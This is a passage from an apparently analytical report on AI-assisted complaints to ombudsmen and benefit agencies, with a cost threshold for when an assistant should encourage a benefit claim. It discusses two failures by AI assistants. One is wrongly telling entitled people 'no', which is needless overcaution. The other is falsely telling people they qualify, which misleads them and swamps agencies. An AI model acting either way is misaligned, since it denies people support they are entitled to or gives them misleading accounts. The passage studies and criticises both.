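Staff at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, reviewed a small sample of cases. Up to a third of people's replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be written by AI or with a lot of help from it, its chief operating officer reports in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026). In the most extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Harris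 also reports that AI helps some vulnerable people explain their complaints, and that the problem is not yet major for the sector.

Total complaints have risen sharply, but AI's share of the rise is unknown. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* reports 27,625 complaints about English authorities in 2025–26, up 33 percent in a year. Complaints about benefits and tax grew by 65 percent. The ombudsman blames failing services. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales reports a 29 percent rise in complaints about public services. Neither ombudsman mentions AI. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad increase, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analyzed AI's role.

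More complaints can mean that more people are finding a remedy. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 54 percent more complaints in 2025, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by 19 percent, to 492, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). That meant a fall from about 18 to 14 inquiries per 100 complaints. AI may have led people to submit many complaints that the office couldn't pursue, but there were also about 80 more inquiries than the year before.

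Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute most of a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning had improved. But if the success rate stayed the same, 55 percent more cases would mean 55 percent more successful ones.

Evaluators should therefore separate the extra cost of processing valid claims, which is the agency's job, from the extra cost of processing claims that had no reasonable prospect of success. Only the second belongs under false encouragement, and none of these reports counts such claims.

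Wasted applications can also hurt entitled people by making them wait. In October 2026, 88,500 requests to reconsider a Universal Credit decision were outstanding, along with 71,000 for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The answer doesn't link the backlog to AI, but in a queue that long, each hopeless request delays someone with a good case.

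Agencies may respond by making it harder to apply. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had added obstacles such as fees, identity checks or limits on the number of requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that these obstacles particularly deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. An assistant that encourages too many hopeless claims could therefore cause other people to miss out on what they are entitled to, including people who have never used it.

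### When to say "apply and find out"

An assistant often can't be sure whether someone qualifies. Whether it should encourage them to apply depends on the chance that they are entitled and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let:

- *q* be the chance that this person is entitled, given what they have told the assistant
- *H* be the average harm from telling an entitled person "no"
- *W* be the average cost of telling someone who isn't entitled to apply

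Discouraging the person has an expected cost of *q* × *H*, and encouraging them has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *W*. Encouragement is the better choice when:

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 25 percent if a wrong "no" does three times as much harm as a wasted "yes".

In the main example, 10,000 wrong "no" answers cost people $2.88 million, so *H* is $288. Each wasted application costs $250, and 40 percent of people who are told to apply do, so *W* is $100. The threshold is 100 / 388, or about 26 percent. An assistant should therefore tell someone with a 30 percent chance of being entitled that it is worth applying, even though they will probably be turned down. Counting the time that entitled people spend on their applications would raise the threshold by about one percentage point.

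The threshold falls as the award gets larger. The first row below uses the Pennsylvania study's three-year value for someone on SNAP's minimum benefit, and the last row uses its value for someone in greater need. All other assumptions in the three rows are the same as in the main example.

| Value of the award | Harm per wrong "no" (*H*) | Encourage a claim if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $576 | $92 | 52% |
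| $1,800 | $288 | 26% |
| $6,408 | $1,025 | 9% |

More caution is needed when agencies pay a benefit on the claimant's own figures and check them later. If the chance of a wrong payment were 30 percent instead of 5, each wasted application would cost $500, *W* would be $200, and the threshold for an $1,800 award would rise from 26 to 41 percent. Weighting by need, for example by counting each dollar lost by an entitled person as two, would instead lower the threshold from 26 to 15 percent, provided that the people who apply in vain are not equally poor.

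Very low thresholds could create the overload that agencies complain about. If people with a 9 percent chance of being entitled all applied, about ten would be turned down for each one who qualified. That may be acceptable with a few hundred applicants but not with a few hundred thousand, because so many applications would delay everyone else's and add to *W*. An agency should recalculate the threshold as its queue grows.

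The rule also requires the assistant's probabilities to be accurate. Testers can check this on cases with a known reference eligibility. About 30 percent of the people to whom the assistant gives a 30 percent chance should turn out to be entitled. If only 10 percent are, the assistant will send too many people to apply.

Before using the threshold, the assistant should ask for any missing fact that could settle the matter. For example, asking whether anyone in the household is elderly or disabled can settle whether $4,000 in savings is too much for SNAP in Indiana, and it takes far less effort than applying. If doubt remains and the assistant recommends applying, it should also explain the reason for the doubt, how long the form will take and any risk of having to repay. Telling people they qualify when they have only a 30 percent chance would be false encouragement, even when applying is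 the right advice.
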